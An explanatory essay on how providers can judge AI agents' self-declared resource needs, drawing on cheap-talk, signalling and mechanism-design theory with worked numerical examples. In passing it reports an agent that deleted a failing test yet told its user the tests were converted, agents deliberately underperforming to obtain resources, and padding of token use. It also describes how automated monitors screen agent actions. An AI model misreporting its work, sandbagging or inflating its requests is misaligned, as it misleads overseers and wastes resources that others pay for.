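# Trusting AI agents' declared resource needs when checking them is costly

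## What is the problem with letting AI agents declare their own resource needs?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, calls other software and sometimes starts further agents. These steps use resources that others control. A scheduler allocates memory and processor time. A cloud operator sells tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. An orchestrating agent picks which of its helpers gets the stronger model, and a person decides whether the agent may access the live database. The provider is whoever controls the resource and decides on the request. Often the provider has little information beyond the agent's declaration, which is its own statement of what it needs. The provider can believe the declaration, refuse the request, or spend effort checking it.

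Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move an old payment system to a new database. The provider starts each agent with 8 gigabytes of memory and 200,000 tokens. After forty minutes, the agent has read some three hundred files and asks for 64 gigabytes and two million tokens, saying that the test suite loads a whole year of transactions at once. That may well be true, but the provider sees only a one-line request. To check it, the provider would have to read the same files and understand the same tests, which is a fair part of the job it wanted the agent to do. From here on, the agent's need means whatever the provider would grant if it knew the task as well as the agent does.

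### What the agent knows and the provider doesn't

Economists call this private information and usually analyse it as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to somebody who knows more about the work and may want something different. (This use of "agent" is much older than AI, and the agent was typically an employee.) The position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the same analysis fits systems in which a supervising model hands subtasks to other models. It gives three reasons why the supervisor is poorly informed about the agents. First, each agent works from its own context window, the limited text it can take into account at one time, and the supervisor has not seen that text. Second, the agent's behaviour comes from numerical parameters that people can read but can't easily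 interpret. Third, the supervisor receives only some of the agent's reasoning or none at all, and what it receives is often an explanation composed after the fact.

An AI agent's information is less private than a human borrower's or employee's. A bank can't read a borrower's mind, but a provider with access to the logs could copy the agent's entire context into a second model and ask that model to judge the request. The second reading also uses tokens, and the second model may judge badly. Much of what the agent knows is therefore accessible but expensive to check, which is the situation models of costly inspection were built for. Other declarations are unverifiable, either because no inspection can test them or because no inspection that could is worth its cost.

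The same literature separates the agent's hidden information before the deal (adverse selection) from its hidden actions afterwards (moral hazard). Overstating a need is adverse selection, and wasting the granted resources is moral hazard. Computing providers can usually meter consumption, but metered use is a poor check on the declaration, and treating it as one confuses the two problems. An agent that received two million tokens and used 1.9 million may have needed them, or may have used them only because they were available.

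### Why an agent might ask for too much

Agents probably ask for more than they need most often because extra resources help a little and someone else pays for them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, varied agents' token budgets from low to high and concluded that a model's capability is a curve over the compute it may spend on a task, rather than a single score. For instance, spending the budget on parallel attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If an agent is trained on task success and bears none of the token cost, a larger allowance is worth having even when the last million tokens add almost nothing. AISI measured performance, not requests, so the claim that agents ask for more because they do better with more is an inference.

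Pricing can also give an agent a reason to overstate its needs. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that many AI contracts charge by the token, which rewards an agent for artificially long answers if it is trained to increase the profit of the company selling it. The paper adds that much of an agent's work, such as changes to background files, happens out of the client's sight. Requesting more tokens than a task needs would be the same kind of padding, done before the work starts.

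The agent may also have picked up goals of its own. Rauba and colleagues rely heavily on this possibility, and mention the case of an agent that deliberately underperforms to get access to resources. Much of the evidence they cite comes from simulated settings in which a model faced replacement, so it is only indirectly relevant to resource requests.

A provider shouldn't count on designers to remove an agent's motive to misreport its resource needs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that designers can't write down everything they want, any more than the parties to a contract can, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is optimizing. The chapter also notes that, although most humans dislike work, designers can ostensibly choose an AI agent's reward so that it doesn't shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. That solution is least reliable when the provider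 did not build the agent, as when a cloud operator serves agents from many companies.

### Why the provider can't just check

Compute is too scarce for the provider to grant every request. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI lists its May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens seems to be rising much faster than supply. Model use is also expensive. According to OpenAI figures in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 worth of models a day at list prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

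AI agents are deployed in numbers too large for people to check every resource request carefully. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni's Reuters report on those figures, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. If each agent made one resource request a day and a person needed five minutes to judge it (both numbers are invented for illustration), checking the requests would occupy more than three hundred people full time.

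Anthropic does screen every action those agents take, using checks that require little effort. An automated monitor passes or blocks each action, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and that about 50 reach a human, so the more laborious check covers only about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The monitor's job is also easier than a resource provider's. It looks for actions that should not happen, whereas a request for 64 gigabytes looks innocent, and a provider can tell whether it is excessive only by examining the task.

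People who have to check every request often stop checking carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time many stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate doesn't show how many requests were justified, because it could be this high whether careful users were approving honest agents' requests or bored users were approving whatever they were asked.

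### Lies, mistakes and two kinds of need

An agent makes a false claim when it declares more than it needs. The claim is a lie if the agent had already worked out its true need, and a mistake if it hadn't. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, describes an unusually clear case of misreporting. An agent that was updating a set of tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing one, but told the user in its summary that the tests had been converted. The study found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of sessions. These agents overstated their results, not their needs, but showing that an agent lied about its needs would require similar evidence, namely a record that it had the right answer and reported a different one.

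An agent can misstate its needs without intending to. In the model of Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, an agent does not know its own abilities perfectly and has to use resources on experiments to learn them. An agent that must predict its own token use before it starts may also get it wrong. A penalty can discourage lying, but if the provider imposes it on an honest agent with a poor estimate, it mostly punishes bad luck or teaches the agent to ask for too little and fail halfway. Most of the economic theory assumes that claimants know their own type, so it treats every false claim as a lie.

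Agents also declare different kinds of needs. Some are for quantities, such as tokens, memory and time on a GPU (the processor that runs most AI models). The provider can grant half the amount requested, monitor consumption and take back what sits idle, and a wrong grant usually wastes resources. AgentCgroup's resource hints carry requests of this kind. A capability need is a need for a tool, a permission or a stronger model. A provider can seldom grant part of a permission to write to a payment database, and one wrongful use of it may do damage that monitoring can't undo. A stronger model falls in between, since it mainly costs more per token. But the claim that the weaker model would fail is a prediction, and the straightforward way to check it is to let the weaker model try first and pay for the attempt.

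### A numerical example

All the theory that follows uses one hypothetical example with made-up numbers. An agent has high need with probability 0.3 and low need otherwise. The agent knows its need, but the provider knows only the probability. The agent may ask for a large grant. If the provider refuses, the agent keeps its ordinary allowance and both get a payoff of zero. Inspection lowers the provider's payoff by 1 and reveals the need perfectly. An agent caught making a false claim loses the grant and incurs a penalty of 3.

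| What happens | Provider | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| High need, large grant, no inspection | +6 | +2 |
| Low need, large grant, no inspection | −4 | +2 |
| Refusal, no inspection | 0 | 0 |
| High need, inspection, then large grant | +5 | +2 |
| Low need, false claim, inspection finds it | −1 | −3 |

The agent gains the same 2 from a grant whether or not it needs it, so both types want the grant and only the provider cares which type receives it. With full information, the provider would grant only the high-need agents' requests and earn 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 per request on average. No arrangement can do better, so the shortfall from 1.8 measures how much the provider loses because the agent's need is private information.

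Without any check, the provider has to act on a belief. If it thinks the need is high with probability p, an uninspected grant is worth 6p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.4. The starting belief of 0.3 falls short. A declaration helps if it can move that belief, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move: take the probability that a high-need agent asks, and divide it by the probability that any agent does, each weighted by how common the types are. Suppose every high-need agent asks for the large grant and half of the low-need agents do too. Then

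P(high need | request) = 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46,

and the provider should grant. If all the low-need agents ask as well, the request carries no information and the belief stays at 0.3. If none of them do, it jumps to 1. How far to trust a declaration therefore depends on how agents with low need behave, and their behaviour depends in turn on how far the provider trusts declarations.

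Economists resolve this circularity with the concept of an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, such that neither party could do better by changing only its own. Where information is private, the provider must also derive its beliefs from the agents' actual strategies by Bayes' rule. An equilibrium is separating if agents with different needs send different declarations, and pooling if they all send the same one.

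Sometimes no stable outcome exists in which everyone behaves predictably. If the provider in the example grants every request without inspecting it, all the low-need agents ask, and the provider loses money. If it inspects every request, no low-need agent asks, and it pays 1 each time to confirm a claim it could have trusted. So it stops inspecting, and the false claims return. A stable outcome can instead involve mixed strategies, in which a party chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Individual agents don't have to randomize, as long as a certain share of the low-need ones ask.

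### Reacting to a message, or fixing the rule first

The order of moves matters a great deal. In a signalling game, the agent learns its need and declares it, and the provider then does whatever looks best at that moment. The provider may have said it would inspect, but nothing holds it to that. In mechanism design, the provider moves first and binds itself to a rule, such as inspecting a fixed share of requests regardless of what it thinks of them, and the agents choose their declarations knowing the rule. The ability to bind oneself is called commitment. It is valuable because once inspections have deterred false claims, each further inspection looks like a waste of money, and the provider is tempted to break the rule even if it is a good one.

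Rauba and colleagues describe a mechanism as a pair of rules: a decision rule that assigns an outcome to every possible report, and a transfer rule that attaches payments, rewards or penalties. In the example, the decision rule would determine who gets the large grant, and the penalty of 3 is a transfer. Inspection extends this textbook version by letting the penalty depend on the true need as well as the report. A software provider may find it easier than a tax office to commit to an inspection rule, because it can write the rule into code, though somebody can usually edit the code.

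Nearly all of this theory comes from economics, where the claimants were borrowers, taxpayers, divisions of a firm and applicants for grants. There seems to be no published model of exactly this game with AI agents as claimants, so applying the results to them is largely inference. Hadfield and Koh warn against simply relabelling the humans in economic models as AI agents. They cite experiments in which language models behaved much like textbook maximizers, but also work disputing that the models have stable preferences, and they note that small departures from human behaviour can grow large in equilibrium. A taxpayer wants to avoid a fine, but the penalty of 3 in the example will affect an AI agent's declarations only if it stands for something that changes what the agent does next. That could be a lower reward in training, a worse place in the queue, or a charge to a user who then reconfigures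 the agent.

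## Can a declaration carry information if it is free and cannot be checked?

The penalty of 3 in the running example matters only if the provider sometimes inspects. Suppose now that it never does, because the declaration cannot be checked. If the declaration is also free to send, economists call it cheap talk, and it affects the two parties only through the provider's response. Cheap talk can still be informative, but only if agents with different needs want different things from the provider.

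### When every agent wants the large grant

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who has a demanding job that suits someone of high ability and another job that suits someone of low ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the employer her ability, and the employer believes her because she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, since she would make it either way.

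*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general argument. Suppose agents use two declarations, A and B, and every agent prefers the provider's response to A. Declarations are free, so any agent that sends B could do better by sending A, and B drops out of use. In equilibrium, all the declarations that agents send must therefore lead to the same response.

In the running example, the response is a probability of getting the large grant. The provider's beliefs after the declarations must average to its initial 0.3, so at least one declaration leaves its belief at 0.3 or lower. That is below the break-even point of 0.4, so the provider refuses. Since every declaration must lead to the same response, it refuses all requests.

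Every agent claims high need, and if the provider granted every request it would earn 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1 on average. It does better to refuse everyone and earn 0, which is 1.8 less than with full information. The high-need agents also lose the 2 they would have gained. Writing longer or more honest requests doesn't help them, because as long as the provider can't check the details, a low-need agent can copy them for free.

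If the share of high-need requests were above 0.4, the provider would grant every request instead. At a share of 0.5, it would earn 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 per request, compared with 3 under full information. Either way, the declaration makes no difference, so the provider can decide from the base rate alone.

Refusing everyone is also inefficient, because large grants for the high-need agents alone would benefit them and the provider and hurt nobody. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) studies cheap talk by a sender whose payoff, like the agent's here, doesn't depend on the facts. It proves, under mild conditions, that the outcome is efficient (nobody could gain without somebody else losing) only if the sender is certain to get its favourite action. Granting every request is efficient, even though the provider loses 4 on each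 low-need agent, because taking those grants back would hurt the agents that hold them.

### When the agent wants only a little more

The impossibility argument does not hold if agents with different needs prefer different grants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this case. Suppose the agent's need t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, where 1 might stand for 64 gigabytes of memory. The provider wants the grant y to equal t and loses (y − t)² if it misses. The agent wants 0.05 more than it needs and loses (y − t − 0.05)². Both parties know about this bias.

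Exact numbers can't be credible here. If the provider took declarations literally, an agent with a need of 0.40 would declare 0.45. A provider that expected this would subtract 0.05, so the agent would declare 0.50, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this escalation rules out only precise talk. If the provider recognises just a few labels, such as small, medium and large, the agent can exaggerate only by claiming a larger label, which may be too big an exaggeration to be worth making.

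The model also determines where the cuts between the labels must fall. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives them for evenly spread types and squared losses, and the same algebra works here with the direction of the bias reversed. When the provider learns that the need lies in a certain band, it grants the midpoint, which is its best guess. An agent whose need is exactly on the cut between two bands must be indifferent between the two grants, because otherwise agents just beside it would switch labels. With squared losses, it is indifferent if its ideal grant lies halfway between the two midpoints:

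tᵢ + 0.05 = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 0.2,

so each band must be 0.2 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. Three bands have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These add up to 1, so w is about 0.133, and the cuts fall at about 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth band is impossible, because the extra widths alone would come to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

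On the 64-gigabyte scale, "small" means a need below 8.5 gigabytes and gets a grant of 4.3. "Medium" covers needs from there up to 29.9 and gets 19.2, and "large" covers the rest and gets 46.9. Suppose an agent needs 25.6 gigabytes but would like 28.8. Declaring "medium" gets it 9.6 less than it would like, and declaring "large" gets it 18.1 more. It therefore tells the truth and declares "medium". The provider doesn't have to commit to anything, because 19.2 is what it would choose to grant on hearing "medium".

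The number of credible labels falls quickly as the bias grows. The table shows the same calculation for other biases. The typical error is the square root of the provider's average squared loss.

| Agent wants this much more than its need | Most bands possible | Provider's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |

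The top band is always the widest. Agents exaggerate upwards, so a claim to need little is easy to believe, while "large" has to cover more than half the range in the three-band case. The provider therefore learns least about the biggest requests, which it would most like to understand. This vagueness also hurts the agent, whose average loss is about 0.018 but would be 0.0025 if it could commit to declaring its exact need.

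Three bands is the maximum, but the parties may end up with fewer. There is also an equilibrium with two bands, divided at 0.4, and one in which the provider ignores every declaration. Economists call the last one babbling. It exists in every cheap-talk game, even when the parties have identical interests, because a speaker has no reason to say anything informative if nobody listens. Sobel reports that in the leading examples both sides expect to do better with more bands. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling implausible among people who share a language and have no reason to lie, since listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The underlying theorem holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected its proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

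The limit of three also assumes that every declaration arrives as sent. *Noisy talk* shows that in the same case, with evenly spread types and squared losses, a small communication error can make the parties better off at almost every level of bias.

Squared losses treat a shortfall and an excess of the same size as equally bad. That is reasonable for tokens if the agent can ask again later, but an agent that needs 64 gigabytes of memory and gets 46.9 may crash. A memory provider would therefore want to grant more than the midpoint, and the bands would change.

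### Ranking several requests

An agent that always wants more can still say something credible if it makes several requests at once. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that, under certain conditions, a sender who knows about several similar, independent matters can credibly rank them even if it couldn't credibly report on any one alone.

In the running example, suppose an agent has two tasks with independent needs and requests the large grant for the one with the higher need, choosing at random if the needs are equal. The named task has high need unless both tasks have low need, so its probability of high need is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. This is above the break-even probability of 0.4, so the provider grants the request. The other task has high need only if both do, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09, so the provider refuses it the large grant. The provider earns 0.51 × 6 − 0.49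 × 4 = 1.1 per pair of tasks, compared with 0 if it ignores the agent and 3.6 with full information.

The agent gets one grant worth 2 whichever task it names, so it has nothing to gain by lying. It does have a reason to lie if one task is worth more to it for some other reason, because it will then name that task every time. It also has a reason to lie if it can start a second agent and have each make one request, since both will claim high need.

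### Akerlof's lemons and advertised skills

If declarations stay uninformative, the mix of agents making them may change. The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970, and it is now known as the market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. Sellers know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too, until in the worst case only lemons remain for sale.

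Resource requests could unravel in a similar way. Suppose needs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the provider learns nothing from declarations, so it grants everyone the average, 0.5. Suppose developers take their agents elsewhere if the grant covers less than three quarters of the need (an invented figure). Every agent that needs more than 0.67 leaves. The average need of the rest is 0.33, so the provider cuts the grant to that, and then every agent that needs more than 0.44 leaves. Each round removes a third of the remaining range, until only agents with trivial needs are left. Whether this happens depends on what else the agents can do. If their alternatives are poor enough that developers accept a grant covering half the need, nobody leaves.

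*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI agents that offer services to one another. The paper covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which AI systems call outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents delegate work to each other. In both protocols, an advertisement describes a skill and how to call it but has no field for how often the call succeeds. An agent that summarises contracts reliably therefore publishes the same advertisement as one whose summaries are fluent but wrong.

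In Mittal's model, each agent has either a high or a low success rate and knows which. An agent gets more work or a higher fee if callers believe it is more reliable, and any agent can advertise anything for free. The pooling theorem follows by the same reasoning as in the large-grant case. Unreliable agents copy whichever advertisement makes an agent seem most reliable, so callers treat every agent as having the average success rate.

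Mittal then lets developers pay to turn an unreliable agent into a reliable one. Because the advertisement can't convey the improvement, the payment earns nothing, so no developer makes it and all agents end up unreliable. If reliable agents already exist but can earn more elsewhere than the average pays, they leave.

Reliable and unreliable agents can separate again if a test costs the unreliable ones more to pass. Let g be what an unreliable agent gains if callers take it for a reliable one. Passing the test costs a reliable agent c_H and an unreliable one c_H + c. Mittal proves that a separating equilibrium exists exactly when c_H ≤ g < c_H + c. The test must cost little enough that reliable agents will take it, but enough that unreliable agents would lose more by faking it than they would gain.

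The paper contains no experiment on real agents, only a small simulation without a language model, in which Mittal fixed the success rates at 55% and 92%. Reliability falls to 55% when advertising is free and stays near 92% when faking costs one and a half times the gain. This illustrates the algebra but is not evidence about actual markets. The model also does not fit well with the failure it is meant to explain, because its agents know their own quality, whereas Mittal describes the typical failure as an honest one in which an agent is confidently wrong about itself.

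Mittal's agents declare their capabilities rather than their resource needs, but the pooling theorem still applies to declared needs because it requires only that every agent wants to make the same impression. The investment result also applies, in a different form. A developer could have an agent measure its task before requesting resources, but if the provider treats all declarations alike, a careful estimate gets the same response as a guess.

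The remedy works less well for declared resource needs. A caller can test a contract-summarising agent on a contract whose correct summary it already knows, and other callers can reuse the result. But a resource need is specific to one task, so a caller that tests yesterday's database migration learns little about how much memory today's requires.

### Do AI agents always want more?

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI agents prefer more resources regardless of need. AISI's results on token budgets don't show what drawbacks an unneeded allocation has for the agent. For example, a bigger machine may mean a longer wait, a stronger model may respond more slowly, and the user may have to pay for both.

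Suppose that in the running example the large grant involves a wait that costs any agent 1, and that the extra resources are worth only 0.5 to a low-need agent instead of 2. A high-need agent then gains 1 from the grant, while a low-need agent loses 0.5. Each agent wants the large grant only if it needs it. Free, unverifiable declarations now separate the two types completely, and the provider earns the full 1.8 without inspecting anything. The wait isn't enough by itself: if the resources were still worth 2 to everyone, every agent would put up with it. (The wait comes with the grant here. Charging agents for the request itself would make the declaration a costly signal.)

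Whether waiting hurts an AI agent depends on its training and on who bears the consequences of the delay. An agent trained only to finish tasks loses nothing by waiting. But if users notice the delay and reconfigure agents that ask for too much, the agent's interests are at least partly aligned with the provider's. Mittal's premise that an agent always gains from looking more capable is open to the same doubt. An agent that wins work it can't do may fail and end up worse off for having made the claim, as Sally would if she talked her way into a job that was too hard for her.

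Training may also have made an agent averse to lying, in which case the false statement is itself a loss to the agent. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most studies either treat lying as impossible or belong to the cheap-talk tradition, in which lying carries no penalty of its own. Yet Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. In the running example, the large grant is worth only 2, so an aversion worth more than 2 would stop false claims altogether.

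A weaker aversion to lying can leave the provider no better off. If lying lowers a low-need agent's payoff by 1, there is an equilibrium in which about 64% of low-need agents claim high need and the provider grants half of all requests at random. A request then raises the provider's belief that the agent has high need from 0.3 to 0.4, so the declaration carries information. But a grant only breaks even at 0.4, so the provider still earns 0.

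## Can a price or a costly signal replace inspection?

Only whoever trains an agent can make it averse to lying. A provider that merely serves the agent can instead make requests burdensome by making the agent wait, demanding a long written case, or charging credits. If this deters low-need agents but not high-need ones, the request itself is evidence of high need. Economists call such a request a costly signal.

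### When a charge separates the agents

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed the idea for education. Employers can't see how productive an applicant is, and a degree may teach nothing useful. But if studying is harder for less productive people, a wage premium can make a degree worthwhile only for the productive ones, and employers are then right to pay it. The general requirement is called single crossing. For resource requests, it means high-need agents must either gain more from the grant than low-need agents or give up less to send the signal.

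The running example fails this test because both kinds of agent gain 2 from the large grant. They all ask for it at any charge below 2, and none of them do at any charge above 2. If a high-need agent gained 5 instead, only high-need agents would ask at any charge between 2 and 5, and the provider would earn the full 1.8 without inspecting anything.

Whether real agents are more like the first case or the second depends on what their training rewards. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task. To use invented figures, say high-need agents finish 10% of the time with the ordinary allowance, low-need agents finish 85% of the time, and the large grant raises both to 90%. The grant is then worth sixteen times as much to a high-need agent, so single crossing holds easily. It fails if the agent has some use for compute beyond the task, because the grant may then be worth just as much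 to an agent that could have finished without it.

The signal can also cost the two kinds of agent different amounts, as in Mittal's condition for a test that unreliable agents find harder to pass. A provider might ask for the memory log of a failed run. The agent migrating the payment system already has one if its tests load a year of transactions, but a low-need agent would have to fabricate it. If both agents gain 2 from the grant, and the log costs the first 0.5 and the second 2.5, only the first will send it.

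### Waste or payment

When an agent loses 2 by waiting, no one else gains it. Since 30% of agents wait, the average loss across all agents, including those that don't ask, is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Inspecting every request would cost half as much, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and a binding rule to inspect only some requests would cost less still. The provider may prefer the wait anyway, because the loss falls on the agents, whereas the provider would have to pay for inspection itself. A payment of 2 separates the agents equally well, but it transfers the 0.6 from the agents to the provider instead of wasting it.

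The waste from a signal can exceed the value of the information it reveals. Suppose 80% of agents have high need. Without any signal, the provider grants every request and earns 4.0 on average, while the agents gain 4.4. With a wait that lowers the payoff of each agent who waits by 2, the provider earns 4.8 but the agents gain only 2.4, so the total falls from 8.4 to 7.2. In this example, the wait lowers the total whenever more than half the agents have high need. Autor draws the same lesson from Spence's model in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, arguing that a market can produce too much information because revealing it may take more resources than it is worth to society.

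### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Biologists have a standard model of signalling need to a donor. John Maynard Smith published it in 1991 and named it after a wounded English statesman who gave his water to a comrade in greater need. A donor holds one indivisible resource. Its relative, the signaller, is either needy or healthy, and only the signaller knows which. Whoever uses the resource is sure to survive, which counts as a fitness of 1. The other quantities are:

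- a needy signaller loses a if it goes without the resource, and a healthy one loses b, which is smaller;
- the donor loses d by giving the resource away;
- a signal costs the signaller c, whether or not the donor responds;
- each party counts the other's fitness at k times its own, where k is their relatedness (one half for a parent and child).

The donor wants to give only if k times the signaller's loss exceeds its own loss, d. It therefore responds to an honest signal if ka > d > kb, where a is a needy signaller's loss without help and b is a healthy one's. A signaller that asks and receives help avoids its own loss but bears the signal's cost, c, plus k times the donor's loss. Needy signallers ask and healthy ones stay silent if a > c + kd > b. The lowest signal cost that keeps signals honest is b − kd, which is what a healthy signaller would gain by lying if signalling cost nothing.

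Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, point out that this cost doesn't depend on how common need is, while the value of the information does. They prove that honest signalling can be stable and still leave both parties worse off than they would be without signals. Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and k = 0.5, so that the cheapest believable signal costs 0.2. If half of all signallers are needy, a donor that receives no signals always gives the resource away. Counting the relative's share, the donor then gets 1.30 and the signaller 1.40, compared with 1.275 and 1.20 under honest signalling. If only one signaller in ten is needy, a donor that receives no signals keeps the resource, and both parties do better with honest signalling.

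Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen extended the game in 1992 to signals of any strength and to needs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that version, Bergstrom and Lachmann find that both parties do worse with costly signals than with guesswork whenever k is below about 0.82, as it is in most family relationships.

In computing, k would measure how far the provider and the agent share interests. A company that runs both the cluster and the agents has a high k, so it bears the loss when its agents spend hours in an artificial queue. A cloud operator serving strangers has a k near zero, and a donor with so low a k never gives anything in this game because the game has no payments.

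Learning agents don't reliably find the honest equilibrium. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had reinforcement-learning agents play the game and found that in most cases the donor learned either to give without a signal or to keep the resource, depending on the payoffs. But their design makes silence likely, because they set the probability of need at either 0 or 1, so the donor could learn nothing from a signal.

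### Do honest signals have to be expensive?

*Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1998) showed that the Sidney game also allows honest cost-free signals, and that these leave everyone better off than the costly signals studied before. *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* replies that the cost-free signals carry relatively little information, especially when the parties are distantly related. The labels small, medium and large in the cheap-talk model are coarse, so they also carry relatively little information.

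Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, explain why precise signals can also have almost no cost. The cost of a false signal keeps signallers honest, and an honest signal need not cost anything. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but it dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its exact quality at no cost.

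A provider would have to find or build a cost that falls only on exaggeration. Lachmann and colleagues compare a male sparrow's dark bib with a peacock's tail. The bib advertises fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they punish cheats. The tail advertises genetic quality, which a peahen can't check before she chooses a mate, so it has to be costly. They predict costly signals when interests conflict and the receiver can't verify the claim, and cheap signals otherwise. In the running example, occasional inspections and the penalty of 3 make the declaration like the sparrow's bib, a cheap signal that can be tested and punished if false. A declaration that can't be verified needs a price or a costly signal like the peacock's tail.

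### Payments that make the truth pay

When an agent pays a fixed charge, the provider learns only that the grant is worth more to the agent than the charge. Mechanism design offers strategyproof payment rules, under which an agent does best by declaring everything truthfully, whatever the others declare.

The usual construction has two parts. First, the provider's decisions must be monotone, meaning that declaring a higher value for the task never hurts an agent's chances, and declaring a longer run or a larger amount never helps them. Second, an accepted agent pays the critical value, which is the lowest value it could have declared and still been accepted.

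Suppose the critical value for 64 gigabytes is 3. An agent that values the task at 5 pays 3 whether it declares 5 or 50, and it doesn't get the memory if it declares less than 3. An agent that values the task at 2 could get the memory by declaring 4, but it would pay 3 for something worth 2. The same rule discourages agents from misstating how much memory they need. If the critical value for 16 gigabytes is 1, an agent that needs 16 and declares 64 only raises its price from 1 to 3. If it declares 8, its run crashes and it still has to pay.

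*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a provider that must accept or refuse each task on arrival, without knowing what will come next. The provider can't verify the declared duration or demand before deciding. The acceptance rule is a neural network whose structure keeps it monotone whatever weights it learns, and a numerical search then finds the critical value for each request. For example, the network can learn to accept a low-value job that needs only one of two paired resources when the other is busy, but refuse it when the other is free, because a valuable job may soon need both.

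In a simulation built around two such pairs, the rule achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on the total value of completed tasks, calculated with all arrivals known in advance. An earlier strategyproof learner with a linear rule reached 93.8%, and serving tasks in order of arrival reached 89.0%. The advantage disappears in simpler settings. On one small stream of tasks with a single resource, the linear rule reached 99.2%. On a larger stream, another monotone network beat the new rule by 94.6% to 91.2%.

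The proof assumes that an owner values only complete service and gets nothing from extra resources. This rules out the most likely motive for overstating, which is that extra resources are useful. If a task needs 16 gigabytes of memory but would run somewhat faster with 64, the agent may declare 64 and willingly pay the difference. The provider then learns that the extra speed is worth the price to the owner, but not that the task needs 64 gigabytes.

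*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) studies payments for AI agents that buy bundles of computing services. It uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, under which each agent pays for the value that the others lose because it takes part. Truthful bidding is then an agent's best strategy, provided that the system finds the allocation with the highest total value. A fast step-by-step method finds that allocation if the sets of resources behind different services are nested or separate. In the simulations, one partial overlap between these sets made the method miss the best allocation in 14.7% of high-load rounds, and in those rounds truthful bidding was no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy. An exact calculation would keep the guarantee, but it can be too slow for a busy scheduler.

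### Need, or the owner's budget?

All these rules measure what a grant is worth to whoever pays, which depends on wealth as well as need. In the earlier example, high-need agents gain 5. If a quarter of the agents belong to rich owners who feel a charge only a quarter as much, then at a charge of 3, all the rich owners' agents ask, and so do the other high-need agents. The provider's average payoff, before any revenue, falls from 1.8 to 0.3 × 6 − 0.25 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.1. Raising the charge to 6 makes things worse, because only the rich owners' agents ask. Just 30% of them have high need, the same share as among all agents, so the provider can no longer use requests to identify high-need agents.

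Allocating compute by price may not be a problem for a cloud operator that sells to the highest bidder, but it is a serious one for a research cluster or a company scheduler, which wants compute to go to the tasks that need it. One response is to give every agent the same budget of credits that can be spent only on compute. Spending credits on one request leaves fewer for later ones, so such artificial currencies work only if agents make repeated requests. Equal budgets also give too little to an agent whose tasks are always heavy, and an owner can get ten budgets by starting ten agents.

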